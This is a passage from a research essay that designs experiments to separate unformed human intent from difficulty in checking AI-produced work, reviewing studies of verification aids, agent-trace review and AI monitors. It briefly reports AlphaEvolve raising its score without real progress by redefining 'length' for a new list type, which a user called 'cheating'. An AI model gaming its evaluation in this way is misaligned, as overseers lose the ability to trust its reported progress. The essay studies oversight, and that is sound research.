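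One group worked without the aid. Eight groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and another saw a debate made up of two versions of the output, with arguments for opposite verdicts. The groups averaged 72 people, and nobody was in more than one. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was low and it was less accurate than people.

Unaided participants were right 69.3% of the time. The only version of the aid that significantly improved on this showed search results and quotations without any reasoning or verdict, and people who saw it were right 73.3% of the time. It helped when the fact-checker had reached the correct verdict and did no measurable harm when it had not. People who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was correct, with 84% to 86% right, but they were misled when it was wrong, so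 their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The debate had no detectable effect, but it was twice as long as the next longest version, so people may have ignored it. This is another reason to compare aids with placebos of equal length.

The four-percentage-point improvement is uncertain. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of the aid with the unaided group, and if none of them worked, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would look this good. A follow-up with 264 people also found good results for the quotations, but people from the earlier experiments could take part, and practice may have helped them. In a later round, unaided participants scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and a version that included the verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A verification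 aid that appears to help newcomers may therefore not help curators who have used it for a year.

Across the four groups, curators have a standard for 65% of decisions on average, so a critic that raised *v* by only 0.04 would raise *P* by 0.026. The researchers would need about 2,900 curators to detect that in the two-by-two experiment. The size of this sample is a good reason to begin with specialists' findings, which should have a much larger effect, and to test affordable products later. The critic's small effect would not show that evaluation is easy, since participants were wrong about more than a quarter of the difficult sentences even with the quotations.

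*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments in which verification aids did not raise overall accuracy. In one, 192 people each used a language model to answer four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other participants and 75% for the model alone. The difference between the two groups was not significant, but in an exploratory analysis the arguments helped on questions the model got wrong.

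That experiment also had a two-by-two design, because half of each group knew they could earn a bonus for good questioning. It crossed a verification aid with motivation rather than with an elicitation aid, and knowing about the bonus had no significant effect. But it shows that researchers can run this kind of design with paid participants recruited online.

In the other experiment, 106 freelancers did about 20 minutes of online research on each of their 48 questions. All of them saw an answer from GPT-4, and half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research into whether that answer was right. Freelancers with the guidance were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions in the guidance were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The aid may therefore have failed because it was poor,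 so the result does not show how much people would gain from good guidance. From the final scores alone, the researchers could not have told whether the guidance was poor or whether even good guidance would not have helped.

Participants in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answer as they researched it, even when it was wrong. So a curator's feeling that she has checked a plan well is a bad measure of *v*.

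*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in people reviewing a web-browsing agent. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary trace, a log of its steps with screenshots, and often missed small errors. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

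The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. Participants recognised only 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and often missed the others because the process looked reasonable. They recognised 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

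The third study built these lists into a new interface and had 12 participants use both it and the ordinary trace. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few participants. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one, but the confidence interval for this difference also includes zero. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the lists by hand, so an automatic version might do worse.

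Other recent experiments test verification in similar ways. *HANSEL* (2026) had 14 people check web agents' answers with both an ordinary interface and one that let them explore the evidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested how displays of an AI's uncertainty affect checking. Each participant got eight questions under one of four conditions, and the AI was right on half of the questions. All of these studies use questions with fixed answers, so they can be used to estimate how much an aid raises *v*, but not how much that matters when *f* is below 1.

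### When one aid has both effects

The two-by-two experiment assumes that the critic changes only *v* and the sketches change only *f*, but either aid may change both, which researchers call contamination. For example, the critic might report that the last room does not mention the port as it is today, and the curator, who had never considered this, might decide that she wants it mentioned. If such remarks raised *f* from 0.5 to 0.6 while *v* rose to 0.9, the group with only the critic would score 0.66 instead of 0.60. Over a quarter of the critic's apparent benefit would then depend on the curator's new standards, but the researchers would credit all of it to better checking.

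The sketches can have the opposite side effect. A mock-up of the room with the drawings might reveal the bright spotlights that the curator would have missed in a written plan. Museum A, the simulated museum described earlier, shows how this can lead researchers to identify the wrong bottleneck.

The agent-trace studies suggest that contamination will be common. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, several participants changed their goals after they saw partial or finished results, for example by adding dishes to an order once they had seen the menu. In the third study, the interface listed the agent's assumptions as an aid to checking, and three of the 12 participants said they disagreed with some and would have changed them for their own use. They may already have held those preferences, or the list may have prompted them. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities because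 it did not record what participants wanted beforehand.

The tests in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* offer a way to separate the two effects. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests AI monitors that look for consequential choices an agent made without the user seeing them. It has three parts with 100 examples each. One is the test described earlier, in which researchers delete conditions from a task's document. In another, researchers leave the document complete but change five of the program's documented behaviours in ways that its existing tests don't catch. The third uses real conversations between people and coding agents, cut off just before the user objects to something, and the monitor has to identify the decision behind the objection.

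A monitor that reports when a program breaks its own documentation is purely a verification aid, because someone has already written the requirement down. When the documentation doesn't cover a choice, the monitor's report may lead the user to form a requirement. In the real conversations, some users probably objected based on a standard they already had, while others formed one when they saw what the agent had done.

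The best monitor still scored only 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the right decision in the real conversations. It used the paper's method of organising the evidence, which raised the scores of seven of the eight models tested. The benchmark tests only the monitors, so it does not show whether they help people oversee agents better. In one of the paper's five demonstrations, a research plan listed two measures of success, accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases that a system finds), without ranking them. The monitor flagged this and the user chose accuracy, so a tool for reviewing an agent's work also prompted the user to set a priority.

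To reduce contamination, researchers can restrict both aids. They can limit the critic to reporting whether the plan meets each requirement that the curator has already listed and citing the evidence, without suggesting improvements. This critic would catch the false invoice but would not comment on the last room. The researchers can also have the curator use the elicitation aid before any plan exists, with sketches that they have prepared. She returns the sketches before the plan arrives, so that she cannot compare the two to look for mistakes.

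These restrictions may not fully work, so the researchers should take both direct measures in all four groups. If curators with the sketches catch more of the planted errors than curators with the placebo, the sketches have also improved checking. If curators with the critic settle more decisions while reading the plan, the critic has also helped them form standards. The researchers can measure this by asking the curators about the undecided points again after they have read the plan.

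Some standards may form only when people see finished work, as Shankar and colleagues' study suggests. An elicitation aid that comes before the plan cannot help with those standards, so the pure experiment would underestimate how much unformed intent matters. A critic that is not allowed to mention anything new is also less useful than an ordinary critic. Researchers who can run only one experiment should use the pure versions if they want to identify the bottleneck, and the ordinary versions if they want to predict what a museum would gain from buying the aids.

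### Questions and examples

Elicitation aids are tools that ask people what they want or show them examples. A question about reading level is enough to reveal the curator's unstated requirement for the wall texts, but for the last room she may need sketches to react to.

A tool that only asks questions therefore mainly helps people articulate their intent, while examples can also help them form it. A question may also help form intent by starting someone thinking. Kim and colleagues ruled this out for their simulated users, but it is still unknown how often a question alone leads a real person to form a standard.

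*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment with an aid that only asks questions. Each participant looks at a picture and writes a description from which an AI should recreate it as closely as possible. An assistant then asks up to 15 clarifying questions, one at a time, and the participant can stop at any point. The AI generates a single image at the end, from a description that the assistant writes and the participant does not directly see. This tests articulation cleanly, because participants know from the start exactly what the result should look like and see no output along the way that might change their minds. But even an assistant that did perfectly on this test might not help someone who had no picture in mind.

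Researchers could separate the two functions by expanding the two-by-two experiment to six groups. Curators would receive questions, sketches or a placebo, and half of the curators in each condition would also have the critic. The questions and the sketches should cover the same 20 decisions and take the same time. If the questions improved the exhibitions as much as the sketches did, the curators' main problem was probably putting their intentions into words. If only the sketches helped, it was more likely forming those intentions in the first place.

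A second test would use sealed records like those in the before-and-after design. These records distinguish requirements that a curator states only when the list of decisions reminds her from points that she still marks "not decided". The researchers can then count how many decisions of each kind the aid resolved. Because the list is itself a set of questions, it will already have drawn out some of the answers that the question-only aid would have. A separate group of curators should therefore start without the list, to show how much the aid's questions help people who haven't already been asked them.

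Examples are also more likely than questions to limit the options a curator considers. A curator who sees only two possible endings may pick one and never think of a third. The researchers should therefore vary the sketches at random and ask again weeks later, as with the plans in the before-and-after study. Otherwise an aid that steered curators toward an ending could look better than one that helped them think.

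### Has anyone tested both kinds of aid together?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary a verification aid and an elicitation aid independently, though one may exist, since the relevant work is spread across AI safety and human-computer interaction. Studies of tools that combine both aids are not a substitute. Comparing a tool that asks questions and checks the result with a tool that does neither tests only two of the four combinations of aids, so any improvement could come from the questions, the checking or the interaction between them.

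*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, has some of the features this kind of test needs. Participants read three scenarios, each with a list of requirements, and send an assistant a request written by the researchers. They then judge the response against the requirements while also considering their own preferences. Each response contains three paragraphs about separate decisions, and participants select any paragraphs they would want to change before using the response. This measure is closer to the curator's situation than an answer key, because a participant can reject a paragraph that meets every requirement.

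A participant's verdict on a response does not by itself show why she reached it. If she rejects the response, she may have held the relevant preference before she read the scenario or formed it while reading the response. If she accepts a response that breaks a stated requirement, she may have missed the error or decided that the requirement did not matter to her.

Researchers could use a task like this for a small pilot of the two-by-two experiment. Before participants see any response, they would say what they want on each of the three decisions, or that they have not decided. Half would first see contrasting examples, and half would later receive a critique confined to the listed requirements. The researchers would plant an error in some of the responses and ask participants for their preferences again a few weeks later. Because each scenario has only three decisions and participants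 have nothing personal at stake, the pilot would provide little evidence about exhibitions. But before researchers try to recruit hundreds of curators, it could show whether the critique changes only how well people check and the examples change only how much they have decided.

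## What would a study over weeks of joint design work add?

The comparison of sealed standards and the two-by-two experiment both end before the exhibition opens, so neither can capture what the curator learned when she watched the former shipyard workers leave. A longer study could do so by following people through a *co-design task*, in which a person and an AI develop both a product and its requirements, and continuing until the product had been in use for a while. Researchers have run parts of this study, but the full protocol described below is only a proposal.

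### What a single session misses

Some standards form only through use. Kwan and Berry, in *Specify First or Build First?*, describe a drawing program whose customer, Berry, had already used prototypes built by earlier students. The developer, Lihua Ou, planned to spend two months on the requirements, but Berry had her continue for nearly five, and she wrote 11 versions of the user's manual that served as the specification. Coding and testing then went so quickly that she still finished in the planned ten months. Kwan and Berry acknowledge that the requirements were unusually stable because Berry had learned what he wanted from the prototypes. A study that began when Ou did would have missed the period in which he formed his standard.

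Defects can also go unnoticed for weeks. The false ownership history might be discovered only when a visitor recognises the painting, and a study that ended the afternoon the curator gave approval would record a satisfied user. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which observed developers supervising coding agents for about 40 minutes each, lists the short window as a limitation because real projects run over many sessions.

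Goals may also settle or revert after a session ends, as when the curator wanted a large screen in the entrance hall and later decided against it. The 28-day experiment in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* followed shorter ones in which people stated their preference immediately after a conversation, when the preference might have been a passing effect. A series of records makes it easier to tell passing preferences from lasting ones. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark based on people's real activity over time, treats an isolated contradiction in someone's preferences as noise and a repeated one as a possible change in what they want. Researchers could similarly count a change in the curator's standard as lasting only if it appears in two weekly records in a row.

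### Eleven mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

The closest field evidence is *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores each new version. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

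Eleven mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe had access to the system for three months and chose their own problems. Each began with a 45-minute introduction and could then discuss problems with the development team in a shared channel. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks, looked for recurring patterns in the interviews and messages, and used logs of more than 2,300 experiments as context.

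Bäuerle and colleagues coined the term *intentmaking* for discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with an AI system. Most participants started with a brief description and expected to correct what came back. One "deliberately didn't spend too long" thinking about what the system should do, because seeing its guess and fixing it seemed easier. A timeline of one participant's work on a single problem shows short runs at first, then runs of several days once the setup had improved. Several participants published papers based on their results.

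Intentmaking is broader than intent formation. One participant, a mathematician, wanted to slice every edge of a geometric object with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat planes) as possible. AlphaEvolve made little progress because the score gave no credit for near misses, so the mathematician and the development team discussed a score that would give partial credit but heavily penalise missed edges. The mathematician's goal stayed the same, but the conversation changed how to express it in a form the system could use. Bäuerle and colleagues had noticed something similar when working with experts inside the company, who typically started with a clear mathematical objective but did not know how best to define the problem for AlphaEvolve.

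Evaluation was difficult too. The system sometimes raised its score without making progress, in one case by creating a new type of list and changing what "length" meant for it. One participant said that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating." The list trick was a failure of articulation, because the evaluation function did not rule out something any mathematician would reject. It was also a failure of evaluation for as long as the user took the rising score for success.

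The study therefore shows that experts revise their specifications many times over weeks of real work, but not how much of the revision reflects unformed intent. Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish between learning about the mathematical problem and learning how the AI behaves, and either can lead to a new experiment. They did not record what participants wanted beforehand and had no comparison group. They also evaluated an interface they had built themselves. Participants had no strict limits on computing costs, so they could easily try something vague and see what happened. And since a program can score many mathematical results automatically, the balance between unformed intent and evaluation difficulty may be quite different for an exhibition.

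### Problem and solution developing together

Design researchers described goals that change during the work long before people designed with language models. In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) gave nine experienced industrial designers two and a half hours to design a litter system for Dutch trains while thinking aloud. After 26 minutes, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He was shocked to learn that the train's toilets already worked this way, and decided to change the toilets as well. He later asked to discuss his new interpretation of the assignment with the railway company.

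Dorst and Cross conclude that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, rather than settling the problem first, and that a partial solution can change their view of the problem. This is called *co-evolution*. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* found that it also occurred regularly in team-based design practice, where the team leader often initiated it. However, *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, a literature review, found that researchers use the term for a range of different concepts. Two studies that count episodes of co-evolution may therefore be counting different things, so researchers comparing the two limits need a stricter definition of a changed standard.

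The litter study also shows how a shared brief can produce shared goals. All nine designers decided to keep newspapers separate from other litter, and each thought the idea was original. The researchers' information sheets had mentioned newspapers in several places and gave their share of the bins' contents as 40%. If participants in a longer study bring their own projects, the researchers are less likely to plant the goals they later observe.

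In *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984) tested whether building something early helps. Seven teams of UCLA students spent ten weeks writing the same program, which estimates the cost of software projects. Four teams wrote specifications before the program, while three had to build and try out a prototype by the halfway point. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) gives the averages, with quality rated from 0 to 10.

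| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 |

These results fit the idea that people discover some requirements, such as what makes a program easy to use, only when they have something to try. But the prototyping teams also had more programming experience, averaging 53 months compared with 36. The experimenters rated the programs, so the ratings do not show whether anyone who needed the program changed their mind about it. *Specifying and Prototyping* (Berry and Wing, 1984) suggests that specifications and prototypes may both work mainly because they make developers think carefully about the problem twice. This would not explain why the two groups' programs had different strengths, but it is a reason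 to be cautious about concluding that prototypes are especially good at revealing what people want.

Mathiassen and colleagues also report a 1990 follow-up in which two teams at Aalborg University combined specifications with prototypes. Their programs averaged 28 out of 40, compared with about 18 for each group in the original experiment. But the Aalborg students had better tools and fewer competing courses, and Mathiassen and colleagues say results from so few teams are not conclusive. The students kept diaries of their experiences, but neither experiment recorded what each team required of the program week by week.

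### A six-week protocol

*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) proposes comparing the target a user first states with the one she endorses after a long interaction with an AI. In its example, an expert reviews successive versions of a chart, and researchers track how her criteria change. The protocol here adds to this comparison weekly records, a rule for classifying revisions and a verdict after the product has been used.

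Participants bring projects that they already have to complete and whose results they will live with. The curator might bring a small exhibition with a fixed opening date, and others a course, a website or a software tool for their office. They work on these projects with the agent for six weeks. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research recommending at least four weeks for non-linear patterns to emerge. That advice comes from a different kind of study, so six weeks is a compromise between observing several rounds of drafts and keeping participants until the end.

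The curator seals a record of her standard before she starts and again at the end of each week, using the same form as in the before-and-after study. She can add decisions to the list, because some will not occur to anyone until the work is under way. She also predicts which of her requirements she will still hold at the end of the study. *HorizonBench* (2026) describes a survey in which people rated their preferences every two weeks for twelve weeks and forecast their own future ratings. If the curator's predictions are poor, researchers should be slower to treat her confident answers as settled standards.

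Software saves every version of the plan and logs every revision. At the end of each week, the curator marks the parts she accepts for now, and any time she or her colleagues later spend changing those parts counts as *rework*. The log would be more reliable than her memory. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared two years of activity logs from 800 software developers with a survey of 62 participants. Developers who used AI reported that they were more productive but that little else had changed, while the logs showed significantly more writing and editing. The software should also measure the hours, since Mathiassen and colleagues found that people and teams interpreted categories of work differently when they recorded their own time. The curator only has to note which decision she is working on and give a short reason for each revision.

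A month after the exhibition opens, she fills in the form again and says what she would change. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research showing that people's evaluations of interactive products depend on meaningful experiences over time as well as first impressions. Specialists compare the exhibition with her standard from the sixth week and the one she recorded after the opening. If the last room met the earlier standard but she now wants to change the room, her standard changed or formed after the work was finished. If a painting's history violated the earlier standard, six weeks of checking missed a defect.

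### Classifying the rework

An independent expert classifies each piece of rework by judging the earlier version against the standard the curator sealed when she accepted that version. If the version failed the standard, she had missed a defect. If it passed, or the standard didn't cover the point being reworked, her standard has since changed or grown.

| What the curator revises | Her sealed standard at the time | Expert's judgment of the earlier version | Classification |
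|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a painting with a false history | No gaps in ownership from 1933 to 1945 | Failed | Missed defect |
| Ends with the port as it is today | Last room "not decided" | Standard silent | Standard has grown |
| Lets visitors wander between rooms | A single route | Passed | Standard has changed |
| Rewrites the introduction | "Lively" | Impossible to say | Cannot be classified |

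The expert knows which decision the curator revised but does not see the new version or her reason for the change. Seeing them might lead him to find fault with the old version simply because she replaced it.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) draws a similar distinction between users' new requests and their reports of problems in existing code. But its final requirements are the same in every scenario and known from the start. The researchers studying the curator have no list of final requirements, so they depend on her sealed records to determine whether a request is new.

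The rule needs some safeguards. A lender might withdraw a painting, forcing the curator to revise a plan that had no defect, even though her standard had not changed. The researchers should count the hours spent on such revisions separately. They should also check the next sealed record whenever the expert says the earlier version passed. If her standard looks the same, she may have been polishing the plan, and the rework belongs with the unclassified hours. Her recorded standard may also omit a point because she never thought to write it down. The list of decisions makes this less likely, but where it happens, the rule will wrongly count the missing point as growth in her standard.

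Suppose 20 curators complete the study and spend 400 hours on rework, of which 180 hours follow changed or new standards, 140 follow missed defects, and 80 cannot be classified. Depending on where those 80 hours belong, changed or new standards account for 180 to 260 hours (45% to 65% of the total), and missed defects account for 140 to 220 hours (35% to 55%). Because these ranges overlap, the study cannot show which accounts for more rework.

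Better classification might show which cause is larger. If more evidence resolved 50 of the 80 unclassified hours and they split evenly, 205 hours would come from changed standards and 165 from missed defects, with 30 still unclassified. Changed standards would then be the larger cause even if all 30 came from missed defects, by 205 hours to 195. In general, one cause is certain to be larger only if its lead exceeds the number of unclassified hours. The researchers should therefore spend some of their budget on clearer forms and expert time, even if that means recruiting fewer curators.

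Even if one limit clearly accounted for more hours of rework, that would not show it was the bottleneck, because hours are a poor guide to how much each limit matters. Replacing the painting might take only two hours but save the museum from a lawsuit. Rework hours also leave out defects that nobody found, so specialists should audit the final plan against the last sealed standard and report the remaining defects alongside the hours. The protocol cannot show what an aid would have changed, which requires random assignment, as in the two-by-two experiment. It also cannot show whether a curator would have formed the same standard from different drafts, which requires the anchoring control in the before-and-after study.

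### Threats over six weeks

If the curators who find the agent's plans hardest to check leave the study and go back to working alone, those who remain will miss fewer defects, and unformed intent will look more important than it is. The three-month field study in *Working Through Representation* (2026) covered participants' subscription costs and set no minimum amount of use, and all seven participants stayed to the end. But they already used AI agents every day, so less experienced curators may be harder to keep. Researchers should pay people for completing the records, whether or not they still use the agent, and ask those who abandon it for a final standard and a verdict.

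Curators will also get better at using the agent. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports strong learning effects over two days of use in industry, for example with the terminal interface. A curator who learns to write clearer instructions may have less rework in the fifth week than in the second, even if her standard is no more settled and her checking no better. A practice project would let some of this learning happen before the study begins. To measure whether her checking improves, the researchers could also give her a short plan each week with a written standard and a few planted errors. These errors should never go into her real exhibition, where one might go unnoticed until the opening.

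Familiarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions. A curator who trusts the agent more each week might check the plans less and miss more defects, even though the plans are no harder to evaluate. The weekly practice plan may not reveal this, because she knows it is a test. The log can help because it records how long she spends on the evidence before she accepts each part of her own plan.

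The weekly form could also affect the results, because answering questions about a standard can help someone develop or express one. Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Space*, interviewed eight expert users of language models and found that many lacked the vocabulary to say what they wanted until the session prompted them to reflect. Filling in seven forms could help curators in the same way. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly assign some curators to fill in the form only at the beginning and end. The rule would classify these curators' rework less reliably, because their sealed standard might be five weeks out of date. But if they finish with about as many settled decisions and hours of rework as the others, the weekly forms probably made little difference.

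A model update in the fourth week could change both the number of errors and the curator's ideas about what is possible. *Working Through Representation* similarly extended its tool's abilities in week 4 and again between weeks 7 and 9. That made sense for a study meant to improve a prototype, but it would make early and late weeks hard to compare. The best remedy is to use one fixed version of the model throughout. If the provider withdraws it, staggered starting dates help, because the change then reaches some curators in their second week and others in their fifth. Curators should also report any work they do with other AI systems, since a better model may come out before they finish.

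Small samples are the hardest threat to remedy because each curator supplies only one project. Kwan and Berry recall a 1965 experiment on programming methods in which one experienced programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience, and such differences hid the effect of the methods. In the example with 400 hours, suppose one curator spent 60 hours rebuilding a last room after she changed her mind. Without her, changed standards would account for 120 hours and missed defects for 140, so she alone would have changed which cause took more time. Researchers should therefore calculate the share of hours due to each cause separately for each curator, then average the shares across curators. If the shares have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 20 curators give a margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing it to five points would take about 140 curators.

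### A weaker and a stronger model

The protocol can also test the two forecasts that, as AI becomes more capable, evaluation will get harder and unformed intent will account for a larger share of what goes wrong. Researchers could randomly assign curators to a weaker or a stronger model without telling them which they have. Each curator should describe the scope of her project before the assignment, because those with the stronger model might otherwise attempt more ambitious exhibitions.

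Suppose the average rework per project looks like this, again with invented numbers.

| Hours of rework per project | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| After missed defects | 11 | 3 |
| After changed or new standards | 6 | 7 |
| Cannot be classified | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |
| Range for the share from changed standards | 30% to 45% | 58% to 75% |

Changed standards caused only one more hour of rework with the stronger model than with the weaker one. They went from the smaller cause of rework to the larger mainly because curators spent less time fixing missed defects. Percentages alone would seem to support the forecast about unformed intent, so researchers should report the hours as well.

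The drop from 11 hours to three could mean that the stronger model made fewer errors or that its errors were harder for curators to find. If the specialists' audit finds an average of two remaining defects in the weaker model's final plans and five in the stronger model's, evaluation has become more difficult even though curators spend less time on rework. If it finds an average of two in the weaker model's plans but none in the stronger model's, the stronger model probably made fewer errors.

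The stronger model's speed also complicates the comparison. It may revise a room in minutes, so the same change of mind would lead to fewer hours of rework, and researchers should therefore also count how many decisions each curator revised. It may also produce ten drafts in the time the weaker model takes to produce three, which gives the curator more chances to discover what she wants or to be swayed by what she sees. To separate the effect of better drafts from that of more drafts, researchers could give some of the curators with the stronger model new drafts only as often as curators with the weaker model receive them.

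## Can the two limits be separated at all?

Sealed standards, the two-by-two experiment and the six-week protocol all depend on telling unformed intent from evaluation difficulty. But people often do not know what they want because they do not know what their options would lead to. If that is always the reason, unformed intent is just evaluation difficulty, and no experiment can separate them.

### The objection from missing knowledge

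In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works, and he shares the plans online. The design is easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have told him so if he had asked, but the question never occurred to him.

Wentworth cited this scenario in a 2021 comment on Cotra's sandwiching proposal, arguing that the main obstacle to such projects is that people cannot reliably evaluate outcomes. In his description, the person in the scenario does not understand what he wants in enough detail to ask the right questions, much less judge a design.

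This makes a gap in what the person wants sound like the cause of his failure to evaluate the design, when the cause was that he didn't know what it would produce. He surely does not want a nuclear weapon in every garage, so his standard on the point that matters was already settled, and he would have rejected the design as soon as he heard about the bomb.

The curator's last room may be a similar case. Perhaps she had always wanted visitors to leave talking to one another, and learned from the former shipyard workers' silence only that ending with the shipyard's closing does not have that effect. She would then have had a standard from the start without knowing which ending would meet it.

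Decision theory offers a way to state the disagreement. Suppose the curator values each ending *a* according to

V(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*)·u(*o*)

where p(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the ending leads to outcome *o*, u(*o*) is how much she values that outcome, and the sum covers every possible outcome. A gap in p is missing knowledge, and a gap in u is a missing standard. Either one leaves V(*a*) unknown, and either could lead her to mark the last room "not decided", so her sealed record cannot show which she has. In its strongest form, the objection is that u never has gaps.

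Wentworth says that people sometimes get what they thought they wanted and then find that they don't want it, either because they misunderstood their own wants or because they misunderstood the full implications of the change. He does not offer a way to tell which has happened.

### Telling people what every option would lead to

If the objection is right and unformed intent is only missing knowledge, people who know the true consequences of every option should have nothing left to decide. A proposed test is to tell participants those consequences and see whether they are still undecided. Any indecision this removed would have come from missing knowledge, and the rest would be unformed intent.

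The curators first fill in the form listing the 20 decisions. Half of them then learn what each option would lead to for every decision they marked "not decided". For the last room, they might learn how long visitors stay, what visitors talk about on the way out, and what the former shipyard workers think of it. The other curators read equally long notes about the building. Everyone then fills in the form again.

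Suppose each curator starts with eight undecided points. Those who read about the building still have seven, so extra time to think settled one. Those who learned the consequences have three left. On these invented figures, learning the consequences settled four points that extra time alone would not have.

The facts may have settled some of those four by giving the curator a new standard. For example, she might learn that the shipyard ending leads many visitors to call their parents that evening, and decide that an exhibition should do this, though she had never considered it before. Before they reveal any consequences, the researchers should therefore ask her to write down what she wants the exhibition to achieve. Someone who knows the consequences then uses this record to predict which ending she will choose. With only two endings, a guess would be right half the time, so the researchers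 should check that her aims predict her choices better than another curator's aims do.

The curator might also still be undecided because she does not care which ending she gets. To find out, the researchers can make one ending slightly cheaper. If she is indifferent, the saving should be enough to decide her choice, so if she still cannot choose, she was not indifferent. Philosophers use the same reasoning, known as the small-improvement argument, to show that being unable to rank two options differs from valuing them equally.

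| What the curator does once she knows the consequences | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Chooses the ending that her recorded aims predict | She lacked knowledge |
| Chooses an ending that her aims do not predict | The facts helped her form a standard, or she had left an aim unstated |
| Cannot choose until one ending becomes slightly cheaper | She is indifferent |
| Still cannot choose | Her intent is unformed |

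A curator could easily fall in the last row. She knows that the shipyard ending would make the former workers feel honoured but leave their grandchildren thinking the city is finished, and that the other ending would do the reverse. If she still may not know which of these effects matters more to her, then p in the formula is complete but u has a gap.

A defender of the objection could reply that she still lacks one fact, which ending she would prefer after enough reflection. But the same reply could be made about any indecision, so the objection would no longer predict anything. The practical difference would also remain, because a specialist can look up who owned a painting but not what the curator will come to want.

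The sketches in the two-by-two experiment convey facts about how the last room would look, so they might help a curator who lacked only those facts. To test this, researchers could add a group that receives the same facts in writing, with no sketches. If that group settled as many decisions as the group with sketches, the sketches would have worked mainly by supplying knowledge.

### Why full information is hard to supply

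Often nobody knows the consequences. A museum usually shows an exhibition with one ending, so it never learns how visitors would have reacted to the other. The researchers would need something like a touring exhibition that had used both endings.

Even with good records, they could not tell the curator everything, and choosing what to tell her requires a view about what matters. If they report how long visitors stay but leave out what the workers think, they have partly decided for her what the exhibition is for. Asking her which facts she wants does not solve this, because she may not know which ones would change her mind, just as nobody in the fusion scenario thought to ask the question that mattered.

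The wording of a fact can also influence people's choices. "A third of visitors leave in silence" and "two thirds leave talking" might describe the same evening but lead to different decisions. The researchers could randomly assign curators different wordings, and treat a decision as settled by knowledge only if the wording makes little difference to it.

A curator may also read a fact without understanding it. One reply to *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* proposes an AI that helps only when it has good reason to believe the user wants something and understands what it implies. In the fusion case, it would keep talking with the user until he understood and approved of the consequences for society. The researchers could likewise have each curator explain the consequences in her own words before she fills in the form again.

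Experience is a harder case. Reading that the workers will leave without a word is different from being there when they do. If she can decide after watching a film of them leaving but couldn't after reading a description, the film may have shown her something the description left out, or it may have led her to want something new. Her recorded aims would help here too, since they could show whether her choice followed from what she already wanted.

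An incomplete version of the test would still set limits on the answer. Suppose her recorded aims predicted three of the four choices that the facts settled. At least three of the eight undecided points would then come from missing knowledge and at most five from unformed intent, since more facts could only move points from the second group to the first. The researchers could also supply the facts in batches. If the number of undecided points fell from seven to four and then stayed near three as the curators learned more, further facts of the same kind would probably not help. If the number was still falling after the last batch, the researchers would know only that they had stopped too early.

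Another partial version uses hypothetical choices, in which participants must treat the stated consequences as complete. For instance, participants might be told that a fund can restore either one large painting or three small ones, and exactly who will see each painting and for how long. If people remain undecided without being indifferent, the strongest form of the objection is wrong, at least for such choices. The result would not show how often such indecision occurs in real work, where consequences are never so fully specified.

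### Two accounts that keep the limits apart

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Jacky Liang gives specification and verification separate costs. The model divides a task into *E* decisions. On most of them, the agent can predict what the person wants. The remaining fraction, ν, consists of what Liang calls novel decisions. The person's total effort is

*H* = ν*E* + *c*ᵥ*E* + *c*꜀*E* + *c*_d*E*

The four terms are the effort of saying what she wants on the novel decisions, checking the output, correcting errors, and dividing the task into pieces the agent can handle.

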